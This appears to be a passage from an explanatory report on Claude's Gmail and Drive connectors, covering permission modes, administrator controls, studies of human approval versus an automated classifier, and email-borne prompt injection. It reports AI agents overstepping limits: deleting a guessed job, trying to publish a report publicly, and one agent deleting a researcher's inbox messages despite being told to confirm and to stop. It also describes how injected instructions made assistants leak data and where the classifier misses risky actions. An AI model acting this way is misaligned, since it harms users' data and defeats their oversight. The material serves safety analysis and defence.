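This order differs from MCP's own distinction, which lets a server mark each tool as destructive or only additive. Google marks copy_file as additive because copying removes nothing. Sending an email also removes nothing, but it is the hardest action to reverse. A warning shown only before destructive actions would therefore appear when Claude moves something to the trash, which users can undo for a month, but might not appear when it sends an email.

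The table also doesn't show how serious a mistake is. A filter that hides messages from a hospital is easy to delete but could do serious harm before anyone finds it, whereas emailing a colleague the wrong meeting time is trivial even though the email can't be unsent.

### Live editing

Claude can also edit the contents of Google Docs, Sheets and Slides through three other connectors, while the Drive connector still handles searching, uploading and sharing. When the right connector is on, the user can paste a link or ask for a new Google file by name, and the file opens in a pane beside the chat. If the user asks for a "doc" without mentioning Google, Claude creates a file to download instead.

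The user and Claude can edit the file at the same time. Anthropic says that Claude rereads the current content before each change, but advises checking the result when several people are editing. Anyone else with the file open sees the edits live. Google keeps a version history for these files, so an editor can restore an earlier version, though doing so may also undo colleagues' later edits.

The pane works in Chrome, and in Claude's desktop app when the built-in browser is on. Claude can't add charts to Slides, and its edits to Slides may not appear live.

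### What Claude can't see

Claude sometimes makes mistakes because it acts on a message or file it has only partly read. In late October 2026, Anthropic still prevented Claude from opening Gmail attachments, so Claude could reply to an email about an attached contract without being able to read the contract. By late November, Claude could open attachments of up to 12 megabytes.

In an ordinary chat, Claude can open email attachments only if the user has turned on code execution and file creation. It also can't open them if an organization blocks reading email or requires approval for it. If Claude summarizes an email with an attachment, the user should check whether it opened the file.

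Claude gets only the text of a Drive file, so it may miss a report's main finding if that finding appears in an image of a chart. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude also can't see comments or suggested edits through the Drive connector. If a colleague has left the comment "don't share until legal has approved this", Claude could read the whole document and share it without seeing the warning. The separate Docs connector can read comments and suggestions.

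Anthropic's documentation can also mislead users about what Claude can do. The page that calls the Gmail connector read-only was still online in December 2026, and its companion page on Drive mentions searching, reading and creating files but not sharing or trashing them. A user who relied on these pages could connect both services believing that Claude can't send an email or share a file. The list of tools in each connector's settings is a safer guide.

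## Who decides whether Claude must ask first

Anthropic chooses Claude's default settings, and users can change them for their own accounts. In an organization, the Owner limits what members can change, and the administrator of its Google accounts can block the connection. Anthropic began changing the defaults about ten weeks after the August launch.

### The rule at launch

At launch, Claude by default asked for permission each time before it sent, replied to, forwarded, shared, moved or trashed anything. Tom's Guide quoted Anthropic's wording for Drive in its launch coverage, and Anthropic was still using that wording on 29 October.

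Each tool had its own permission, so a user on an individual plan could let Claude reply without asking but still require approval for new messages and forwards. On Team and Enterprise plans, members could turn approval off only if the Owner allowed it, and they could still choose to keep it on.

### Manual, Auto and Skip

Whether Claude asks now also depends on the mode, which applies to a whole conversation. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three:

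- Manual, formerly "Ask before acting": Claude pauses before an action, and the user chooses Allow or Deny.
- Auto: an automated check reviews actions before they run and blocks those it judges unsafe, such as an attempt to send private data to an outsider.
- Skip, formerly "Act without asking": Claude doesn't pause, and nothing checks its actions.

The table shows how each mode treats a tool, depending on the tool's permission.

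| Tool's permission | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without the automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Claude asks | Runs unless the automated check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks | Claude asks |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

In Auto mode, approval normally comes from the automated check rather than the user, so the name "Needs approval" is misleading. A user who sees it beside send_message could reasonably expect to be asked before every email.

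In Auto mode, setting a tool to Always allow exempts it from the automated check as well as from the need to ask the user. A user might have switched the reply tool to Always allow in August to avoid interruptions. If their conversations now start in Auto mode, Claude's replies may go out with no review, while a user who never changed the setting still has the automated check. Switching the tool back to Needs approval restores the check and usually causes no extra questions.

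Anthropic makes an exception for tools that a connector marks as destructive. The system still checks these tools, or Claude asks about them. The exception may not cover sending email, because sending a message deletes nothing and Google may not mark the sending tools as destructive.

When the check blocks an action, Claude asks the user or looks for a safer way to finish the task, which for an email might be saving a draft. If the blocks continue, Claude goes back to asking before each step. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, this happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The limits may differ in other Claude apps.

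Some users see only two of the three modes. On 16 September 2026, Anthropic began merging ordinary chat and Cowork into a single experience whose message box offers only Auto and Manual. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists all three modes for the browser extension.

Anthropic advises users to closely monitor work with real consequences, or to consider switching to Manual for it. Its examples are money, important files and "messages sent as you". The last example covers every email Claude sends from a user's Gmail account, so Anthropic's advice for email is more cautious than the default it now gives most paying users.

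### How the default changed

Auto mode first became a default in Claude Code. Anthropic announced the change on 7 August 2026 and began it on 14 August, four days before Claude could send Gmail messages. In Anthropic's tests, the automated check caught dangerous commands more often than people did.

On 22 October, Anthropic added a note to the same announcement. Starting the following week, Auto mode would gradually become the default for new sessions in "most Claude apps" for people on Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic didn't list the apps in the note. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organizations.

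Anthropic took longer to update its support page for the Google connectors. On 29 October, in the week the rollout was due to begin, Anthropic still told users there that Claude asked for approval by default, and didn't mention Auto mode. A subscriber who relied on this could have started a conversation in Auto mode and wrongly expected Claude to ask for approval.

By 27 November, Anthropic had added "outside Auto mode" to its descriptions of sending email and changing Drive files. It also explained that in Auto mode Claude can take these actions without asking, unless the automated check flags them as risky or the user's organization requires approval. It warned that the check can miss risky actions, and told users how to approve the actions themselves.

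The revised wording is still that Claude asks "by default, outside Auto mode", which is accurate but easy to misread. For someone whose conversations start in Auto mode, Claude now by default asks only if the check finds a problem.

The rollout was still under way in late November, so two people on the same plan could have had different defaults. Anthropic didn't mention the switch in its release notes for October and early November. The surest way to tell which mode applies is to check the permission setting in the message box before asking Claude to send anything.

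Users who last chose Manual in a browser or app keep it for new conversations there, so the new default mainly affects people who have never chosen a mode. The October note doesn't cover the free plan, so the launch rule probably still applies to free users who can send email.

On Enterprise plans, new conversations still start in Manual, except in the Chrome extension's side panel when it runs Cowork. This may change, because Anthropic has since made Auto the usual starting mode in Claude Code on every plan, including Enterprise.

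### How to make Claude ask again

The simplest way to restore the launch rule is to choose Manual in the message box. Claude then asks before using any tool set to Needs approval, in Gmail, Drive and every other connector. Manual doesn't override Always allow, so a user who set a sending tool to Always allow also has to change it back.

Claude saves the choice separately for each browser or app. If someone picks Manual on a laptop, conversations on their phone may still start in Auto, so it is worth checking the setting on each device.

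People who like Auto mode for other work can change only the tools that worry them, using the Always ask permission. It takes four steps on the web or in the desktop app:

1. Open Customize, then Connectors.
2. Select Gmail or Google Drive.
3. Open the Permissions tab.
4. Choose "Always ask" in the tool's row.

Three Gmail tools send mail, so a user who wants to see every message before it goes out has to change the setting for send_message, reply and forward. In Drive, share_file is the obvious tool to change. Moving a file can also expose it, so update_file, which Claude probably uses for moves, needs the same setting.

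With "Always ask", the user's answer replaces the automated check for that tool. If the user allows an email after a quick glance, there is no second review to catch what they missed. Anthropic therefore tells users to review each request before allowing it.

"Always ask" has other limits. Anthropic is introducing it gradually, so some users don't have it yet. It doesn't fully work in Claude's research feature or in Dispatch, which lets users assign tasks to Claude from a phone. Later choosing "Always allow" for the tool or its group, even in a chat, overrides "Always ask". Anthropic says Claude "is built to ask", which describes the design but doesn't guarantee that Claude will ask.

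Scheduled tasks can run when nobody is there to answer Claude's request for permission. If a weekly task sends a report by email and the user has set send_message to Always ask, the task may wait for an answer or finish without sending the report. To prevent this, the user can edit the task and switch it to Manual. When Claude next asks to use the tool, the user can pick "Allow for all scheduled runs", which lets Claude use the tool in that task without asking again.

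A user who wants Claude to draft emails but not send them can block all three sending tools. Claude can still search the mailbox and write replies, which the user then sends from Gmail.

### What an Owner controls

According to Anthropic's training course for administrators, Claude can use a connector for a member only if the organization has enabled the connector, the member's role includes it, and the member has connected their own account.

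An Owner enables Gmail or Drive under Connectors in the organization's settings. Members can request a connector that the organization hasn't enabled, if the Owner allows requests. Requests are on by default for Team plans and off for Enterprise plans. The Owner can approve a request, decline it, or decline it and block further requests for the same connector.

Once the connector is available, the Owner can choose Always allow, Needs approval or Blocked for each tool or group of tools. The choice applies to everyone in the organization, and members can't loosen it. Anthropic's example is letting Claude search and summarize email but not send it.

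In Auto mode, the automated check overrides a member's own Needs approval setting. But if the organization requires approval, Claude asks before each use and the member can't choose Always allow. An Owner who wants a person to see every outgoing email should therefore set the three sending tools to Needs approval for the whole organization.

Owners also have two switches for Auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. One controls whether members can use Auto mode at all, and the other controls whether new tasks can start in it. If an Owner turns off only the second, members can still switch to Auto during a conversation. To block Auto mode entirely, the Owner has to turn off the first, which removes it from the members' menu.

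On Enterprise plans, the second switch was off by default at the end of October, according to Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans*. By late November it was on by default, although new tasks outside the Chrome side panel still started in Manual. If Anthropic later makes Auto the default for Enterprise, the switch may already be set to allow it. An Enterprise Owner who wants to keep Manual can turn the switch off now.

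### An extra approval in Cowork

Cowork has another switch for organizations, "Allow 'Always allow' for connector tools", which is off by default. While it is off, Cowork ignores members' saved "Always allow" choices for tools that can change something. Anthropic says members approve these tools for each task instead.

Anthropic doesn't state outright what happens when a member uses Auto mode while this switch is off. According to its administrator course, members still confirm each write action in Cowork unless the Owner has turned the switch on. Its support page for the Google connectors says that Auto mode can send email without asking unless the organization requires approval. Leaving the switch off probably counts as requiring approval, in which case Claude will still ask many Team members in Cowork before sending an email.

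Approving a task may also cover several actions at once. If a member asks Cowork to answer ten emails, approving the task once might let Claude use the reply tool for all ten. The administrator course, however, describes a confirmation for each write action.

An Owner can settle both points by asking Claude, in Auto mode, to send two harmless emails in one task and counting how many times Claude asks first. On Enterprise plans, the test should use an ordinary member's account, because some limits don't apply to Owners.

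### How roles change the rules

Enterprise plans let an organization set different rules for different teams. An administrator creates a custom role, chooses which connectors and tools it includes, and assigns it to a group of people. Anthropic added these connector permissions on 28 May 2026, nearly three months before the Gmail release.

Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* explains how Claude combines a role with the organization's setting. Claude applies whichever is stricter:

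| Organization's setting for the tool | Role's setting for the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Always allow | The member can choose Always allow |
| Always allow | Needs approval | Claude asks before each use |
| Needs approval | Always allow | Claude asks before each use |
| Always allow or Needs approval | Blocked | Claude can't use the tool |
| Blocked | Any | Claude can't use the tool |

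If someone has several roles, Claude takes the most permissive one and then compares it with the organization's setting. Suppose a new employee belongs to a sales group whose role sets the sending tools to Always allow, and to a trainee group whose role blocks them. The sales role applies and the trainee role has no effect, so the employee can send email through Claude unless the organization's setting is stricter.

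To stop the trainee from sending, an administrator would have to remove them from the sales group or change the sales role. The "View effective role" screen shows the combined result of a member's roles. Changes to a role can take up to 15 minutes to reach members.

These rules apply only to members with the "Custom" role. Members with the built-in User, Admin or Owner roles follow only the organization's setting. An Owner who tests a new restriction from their own account may therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

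A member who runs into a restriction sees a grayed-out tool and a suggestion to contact the administrator. The message is the same whether the restriction comes from the role or from the organization, so the administrator has to compare the settings for both.

Anthropic's course recommends that most organizations start with read-only access and allow write actions later, once a team has shown that it needs them and the person responsible for data risk has agreed. It adds that access is harder to remove than to grant, because members may have built their work around it. For Gmail, this would mean blocking the sending tools at first and later allowing them for, say, a customer support team that answers a lot of routine mail.

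### Who signs in

Even after an organization enables Gmail, by default Claude can't access a member's mail until that member signs in to Google and grants access.

For some connectors, an organization can replace these individual sign-ins with central authorization. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that an administrator authorizes the connector once through the organization's identity provider, the service that manages employees' logins. Members then have the connector from their first login. Removing a departing employee from the identity provider also ends their access to the connector.

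This option doesn't yet cover Gmail or Drive. The ten connectors that Anthropic lists for it include Slack and Notion but none from Google. The company behind a connector has to build support for central authorization, so Google would have to add it for Gmail and Drive. Until then, an Owner can make Gmail available to everyone but can't connect it for them. The option also works with only one identity provider so far, Okta.

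### What the Google administrator decides

A company that uses Google Workspace has an administrator for its Google accounts, who may not be the Owner of its Claude account. This administrator can stop members from connecting even if the Owner has enabled the connector. A member who tries to connect then sees a message that the institution's administrator needs to review the app.

To let members connect, the administrator adds Claude under third-party app access in the API controls of Google's admin console and marks it as "Trusted". Anthropic advises waiting about 15 minutes before trying to connect again. Approving Claude's Drive app also covers live editing in Docs, Sheets and Slides.

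Trusting the app doesn't affect how often Claude asks for approval. A Google administrator who will let Claude read mail but not send it needs the Claude Owner to block the sending tools.

An employee who pays for a personal Pro plan is outside the Owner's rules, but their work mailbox is still under the company's Google administrator. On Enterprise plans, the Owner can also prevent accounts on the company's verified web domains from connecting to Claude accounts outside the organization.

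### Where an Owner's limits stop

Claude could still send email through a browser when the Gmail connector's sending tools are blocked. It can use websites through the Chrome extension or the browser built into its desktop app, so a person signed in to Gmail there could ask it to write a message and click Send. An Owner can add Gmail to the extension's list of blocked sites, or turn off either browser feature.

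Connector permissions also don't cover connectors that members run on their own computers. A technically skilled employee could build a Gmail connector that the Owner's settings don't control, although the Google administrator may still be able to block it from the mailbox.

### Four examples

In each example, the person has connected Gmail, has left their own permission for the sending tool on "Needs approval", and asks Claude to send an email through the connector.

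| Who asks | What happens | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|
| A Pro user in Auto mode | An automated check reviews the email. If it finds no problem, Claude sends the email without asking. If it blocks the email, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. | The user, by choosing Manual or Always ask |
| A Pro user in Manual mode | Claude asks first, and sends the email only if the user allows it. | The user, by choosing Auto or Always allow |
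| A Team member whose Owner requires approval | Claude asks first, even in Auto mode. The member can't choose Always allow. | The Owner |
| An Enterprise member whose Owner has blocked sending | Claude can't send the email in any mode. It can save a draft if the Owner allows drafts, and the member can send that from Gmail. | The Owner |

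## How well approvals and automated checks catch harmful actions

Anthropic replaced most approvals with an automated check because people approved nearly everything Claude Code asked them about, while the check caught many more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tests. Those results come from programming work, so they are reasonable evidence about some mistakes with email and files, such as sending a password to an outsider, but weak evidence about others, such as replying to the wrong person when two contacts share a name.

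### How the automated check works

The automated check in Auto mode is a second AI model, called a classifier, that sorts actions into safe and risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out Claude's explanations so Claude can't talk the classifier into allowing something. It also leaves out what the tools return, such as the text of a file, because that text could contain instructions from a stranger.

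In Claude Code, an action goes through up to four steps:

1. Actions that only read, and edits inside the user's project folder, normally go ahead without review.
2. For most other actions, the classifier makes a quick decision to allow or block, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
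4. If it still finds the action risky, the action doesn't run, and Claude receives the reason.

The classifier compares each action with a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. Anything Claude decides on its own counts as unauthorized until the user agrees to it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and Claude picked the computing job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this because the user may have meant a different job, and the one Claude picked might belong to a colleague.

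According to Anthropic, Claude Code's classifier currently blocks messages that contain sensitive details unless the user's own request authorized those details for that recipient. This rule fits email closely. If a user asks Claude to send a client a quote and Claude includes what the company pays its supplier, the rule should stop the email. If the user had asked Claude to send the client "the full cost breakdown", the same email would probably go out.

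Users can also set limits in the conversation. If someone writes "don't send anything until I've read it", the classifier blocks sending until the user withdraws the instruction, even if Claude concludes that the user has read everything. But Claude Code may lose the instruction when it condenses earlier messages in a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. For Gmail, the closest equivalent is to block the sending tools.

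Anthropic has published less about the check in its other apps, but it says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen Auto mode in all its products. So the check on Gmail and Drive probably works similarly.

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
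| Real actions that went further than the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use because it covers real mistakes Claude made while trying to help. It represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* similarly warns that the check may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous. Requests about email are often ambiguous. "Sort out the invoice with Priya" could mean asking her about it or sending it to her.

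### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published its main comparison of people and the automated check in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a prepared environment and approved or refused its requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

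The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that Auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
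| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the human tester and Auto mode, the two would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only six more than Auto mode alone.

The testers also did worse on the commands that Auto mode missed, refusing 6 of 116 (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15%). A second reviewer helps most when it catches what the first one misses, but most of the commands the testers refused were ones Auto mode had also blocked.

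Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. They refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Tiredness or habit probably explains the fall, but it can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Many testers may never have read the commands closely, or may not have understood them.

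The setting may have made people look worse at catching harmful actions than they are. The testers had no files of their own to lose and were paid to get through a coding session. A programmer who sees a command that would delete a year of their own work has more reason to stop. But the testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands Auto mode would have blocked in the study. This matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. The March figure of 0.4% suggests false alarms are rare, although Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

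### Why people approve so much

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they are evidently willing to disagree with Claude when they have a proposal in ordinary language to consider.

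Users may review an email more like a plan than a command, because they can read it without technical knowledge and usually have an opinion about what it should contain. If so, the 97% figure overstates how readily people would approve a bad email. Anthropic has not published an approval rate for email that would show whether this is true.

Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For these users, Auto mode reviews actions that previously ran without approval.

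Researchers call the gradual loss of attention approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. An app should therefore not assume that someone who always clicks Allow wants it to stop asking. Anthropic has reported approval fatigue, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, considers it a core weakness of asking people to approve each action.

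*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who pays less attention with each request, and finds that referring more actions to this person can make a system less safe. This is a calculation, not an experiment with people, but it fits the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study. The effect is unlikely for someone who approves three emails a day, but might occur when someone asks Claude to answer forty in one sitting.

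Approval requests can also fail because they omit what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that AI agents had caused with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

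### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model rated each session on how much harm Claude had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm rated 7 or higher on a scale of 0 to 10 counted as serious. Level 7 includes deleting rows from a live database.

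Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison has the advantage of using real work, but it can't show that Auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. The percentages also depend on which sessions Anthropic's systems flagged. If they flagged Auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, a smaller share of those flagged sessions would involve serious harm, even if the check had prevented none.

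Anthropic's staff use Auto mode by default, and one incident there resembles a mistake Claude could make in Drive. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing website. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. The error was easy to identify from the action because the user had asked for an internal upload and the new destination was public.

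### Anthropic's case and its critics

Anthropic argues for Auto mode by comparing it with what people usually do when Claude asks for permission, which is click Allow. But in its March article, Anthropic acknowledged that Auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, because it replaces that person's judgment with a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes. It also warned against using Auto mode in place of careful review of important computer systems.

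In a blog post about the August study, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But he points out that Auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He worries less about accidents than about hidden instructions in what an agent reads. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

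Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had already tested the classifier at Anthropic's request. It inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the ones that succeeded. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were much more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate for normal use.

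Two university-led groups have since tested Auto mode independently. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) used simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, which resemble email work more than coding does. For each of 97 tasks, they generated tool calls that the task didn't need and recorded whether Auto mode and four other systems would allow them. In one task, a user asks to change a rent payment after the landlord raises the rent to 1,200. Auto mode allowed the change to 1,200 and refused changes to zero and to 0.01.

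The score weights mistakes by severity. An irreversible action that affects other people or money counts 27 times as much as an unnecessary look at the user's own data. Sending an email would belong in the heaviest class. Weighted this way, Auto mode allowed 30% of the calls that the tasks didn't need, while the standard versions of the other systems allowed 8% to 13%.

Auto mode also refused the smallest share of a set of legitimate calls, 1.3% to 2.5%, compared with 5% to 40% for the other systems. Anthropic seems to have accepted more risk in return for fewer interruptions. That tradeoff suits tasks where the user can repair most mistakes better than it suits sending email.

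Sharma and colleagues instructed Claude to propose each unnecessary call, so the 30% measures what the check would permit if Claude made the mistake, not how often Claude makes it or causes harm. They also gave Auto mode no earlier steps from the task, which may have made its decisions harder. They relied on their own judgment for 73% of the labels that mark a call as needed or unneeded.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm. Without any approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% with Auto mode. The study used other companies' models both to do the work and to review it, so the result is better evidence about Auto mode's design than about the check that Anthropic runs.

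Wu and colleagues' main criticism is that a check that reads only the text of an action can't detect its effects. The same cleanup command might delete temporary files in one project and the original source code in another, depending on how each project is set up. They built a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the reviewing model what changed. In their tests, this reduced harm to 6.7%, or to 10.0% inside Claude Code.

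A request to move a file in Drive looks the same whether the new folder is private or open to a client. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A check could look up who has access to the folder before allowing the move. Email doesn't allow a trial run, but the text and recipients are visible before the message is sent.

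### Mistakes in email and files

A check for dangerous actions can miss an ordinary mistake, such as an email sent to the wrong person. Suppose a user asks Claude to "Reply to Sam that Thursday at 3 works". If the Gmail classifier receives the same material as the one in Claude Code, it gets the request and the proposed reply but not the thread that Claude read. The reply would look safe even if it were addressed to the wrong Sam. Anthropic accepts a similar weakness in Claude Code. When Claude acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked the number up or invented it.

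The table applies this reasoning to some likely mistakes. Its answers are inferences from the design of Claude Code's check, and no one has tested them in Gmail or Drive.

| Mistake | Would the automated check catch it? | Would the user catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| An email includes a password or another client's data | Probably, because the rules cover sensitive details | Yes, if they read the whole email |
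| A reply goes to the wrong Sam | Often not, if the user wrote only "Sam" | Probably, if they look at the address |
| A reply is tactless | Probably not, because nothing in it is dangerous | Probably |
| Claude shares an old version of a file | Probably not, because it doesn't receive the file's contents | Only if they check the file |
| Claude moves a file to a folder that a client can open | Perhaps not, because the request doesn't show who has access | Only if they check who has access |

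For email, people and the automated check would tend to catch different mistakes, so using both could help much more than it did in the study of 1,053 testers. Claude doesn't offer both for a single tool, since "Always ask" replaces the automated check. For files, people have less of an advantage, because they also need information that may not be in the request.

The best evidence on everyday tasks comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

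That is more than four times the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Yan described each action in plain language, the day was short, and the unwanted actions came up often enough to keep people alert. Most of those actions were also less dangerous than the planted commands. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action individually, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport, 12 allowed the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, and 7 allowed a public post saying that the user was traveling. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

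Sending people fewer approval requests didn't help them catch more unwanted actions. In another group, a model let routine actions run and referred only the doubtful ones to the user, including all seven unwanted actions. This cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, but people blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no more than the group that reviewed everything. Anthropic's Auto mode works differently in that it blocks doubtful actions first.

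A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and later approved two thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. People who set Claude's sending tools to "Always ask" could also approve unwanted emails.

Yan's participants had nothing at stake because the assistant couldn't access their real accounts. But Yan cites a real incident in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to. An instruction in a chat is therefore a weaker safeguard than a setting that prevents the tool from running.

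An organization that relies on employees to approve Claude's emails can test whether the employees read them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. In Gmail, the planted error could be a proposed reply to the wrong customer, in a test account where sending it would do no harm. If employees approve most of these replies, the organization could block the sending tools, following Willison's advice to limit what the agent can do. Employees would then see each draft in Gmail beside the conversation it answers, which makes a wrong recipient easier to notice.

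## Hidden instructions in emails and shared files

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in material an AI will read, to make the AI obey the attacker instead of its user. Email suits this attack because anyone who knows a person's address can email them. When the user asks Claude to summarize the day's mail, Claude reads the attacker's message too, and may follow the instructions in it as if the user had given them.

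Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it has retrieved as one sequence, and can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's typed text as if it were part of the program. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim and may never see the injected text, because a sender can hide it from human readers.

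The attacker doesn't have to choose a target. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's test results, points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could mislead every assistant that summarizes it. Files carry the same risk. A stranger can share a document with a Google user, and a job applicant may send one that the user has good reason to open. Claude can now open email attachments, so text in those can reach it too.

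### Three conditions for a leak

Prompt injection can leak private information only when an AI system can access private data, is exposed to text from people the user has no reason to trust, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the leak. If Claude can't reach private data, a stranger's email might cause it to send something foolish, but nothing confidential. If Claude reads only what the user wrote, it can still make mistakes, but no outsider is directing it. If Claude can't send anything out, hidden text may still distort its answers, but it can't make Claude leak the user's data.

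A mailbox contains both private data and text written by strangers, and the August release gave Claude a way to send that data out. The table shows which routes the release opened, but not whether Claude has to ask before using them.

| Way out | Before 18 August 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Email from the user's Gmail account | Only if the user sent a draft | Yes |
| Sharing a Drive file with an outsider | No | Yes |
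| Moving a Drive file to a folder that outsiders can open | No | Yes |
| Inviting an outsider to a calendar event | Probably | Probably |

The last row is an inference. Claude could create calendar events before August, and Tom's Guide lists managing guests among the Calendar connector's functions. Invitations can contain text, so an attacker may have been able to use them to extract private data from people who had connected their calendars, even before Claude could send email.

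In 2025, researchers found all three elements in a single connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read text that strangers had posted publicly, open private code, and publish what it found. Claude's Gmail connector has had all three since August.

The elements can also come from different places. Hidden text on a web page could lead Claude to search a mailbox and send what it finds through Slack. Anthropic lets users turn connectors on and off for each conversation, so someone using Claude to read unfamiliar websites can leave Gmail off.

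For subscribers whose conversations now start in Auto mode, the risk from hidden instructions changed when Claude gained the ability to send emails, and again when it stopped requiring their approval.

### Documented cases

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email and documents. A stranger's email could cause Copilot to leak information from the user's mail and files, even if the user clicked nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

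Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own office product, had a similar problem in early 2026. VentureBeat reported that PromptArmor, another security company, used hidden instructions to make Cowork send out a user's private data. Cowork restricts which internet addresses Claude can contact, but it allowed a connection to Anthropic's own service, and the attack sent the data through that connection. The attack worked on Claude Haiku, a small model, and on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

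Both were researchers' demonstrations of what an attacker could have taken, not actual thefts. By mid-2025 Willison had listed similar flaws in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Claude's iPhone app. He found that the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left.

That remedy is much harder to apply to Gmail. A company can block a forgotten internet connection without users noticing, but blocking the route that email takes would stop Claude from sending any email. Anthropic instead has to make Claude ignore hidden instructions, or block the harmful messages while letting the others through.

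### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

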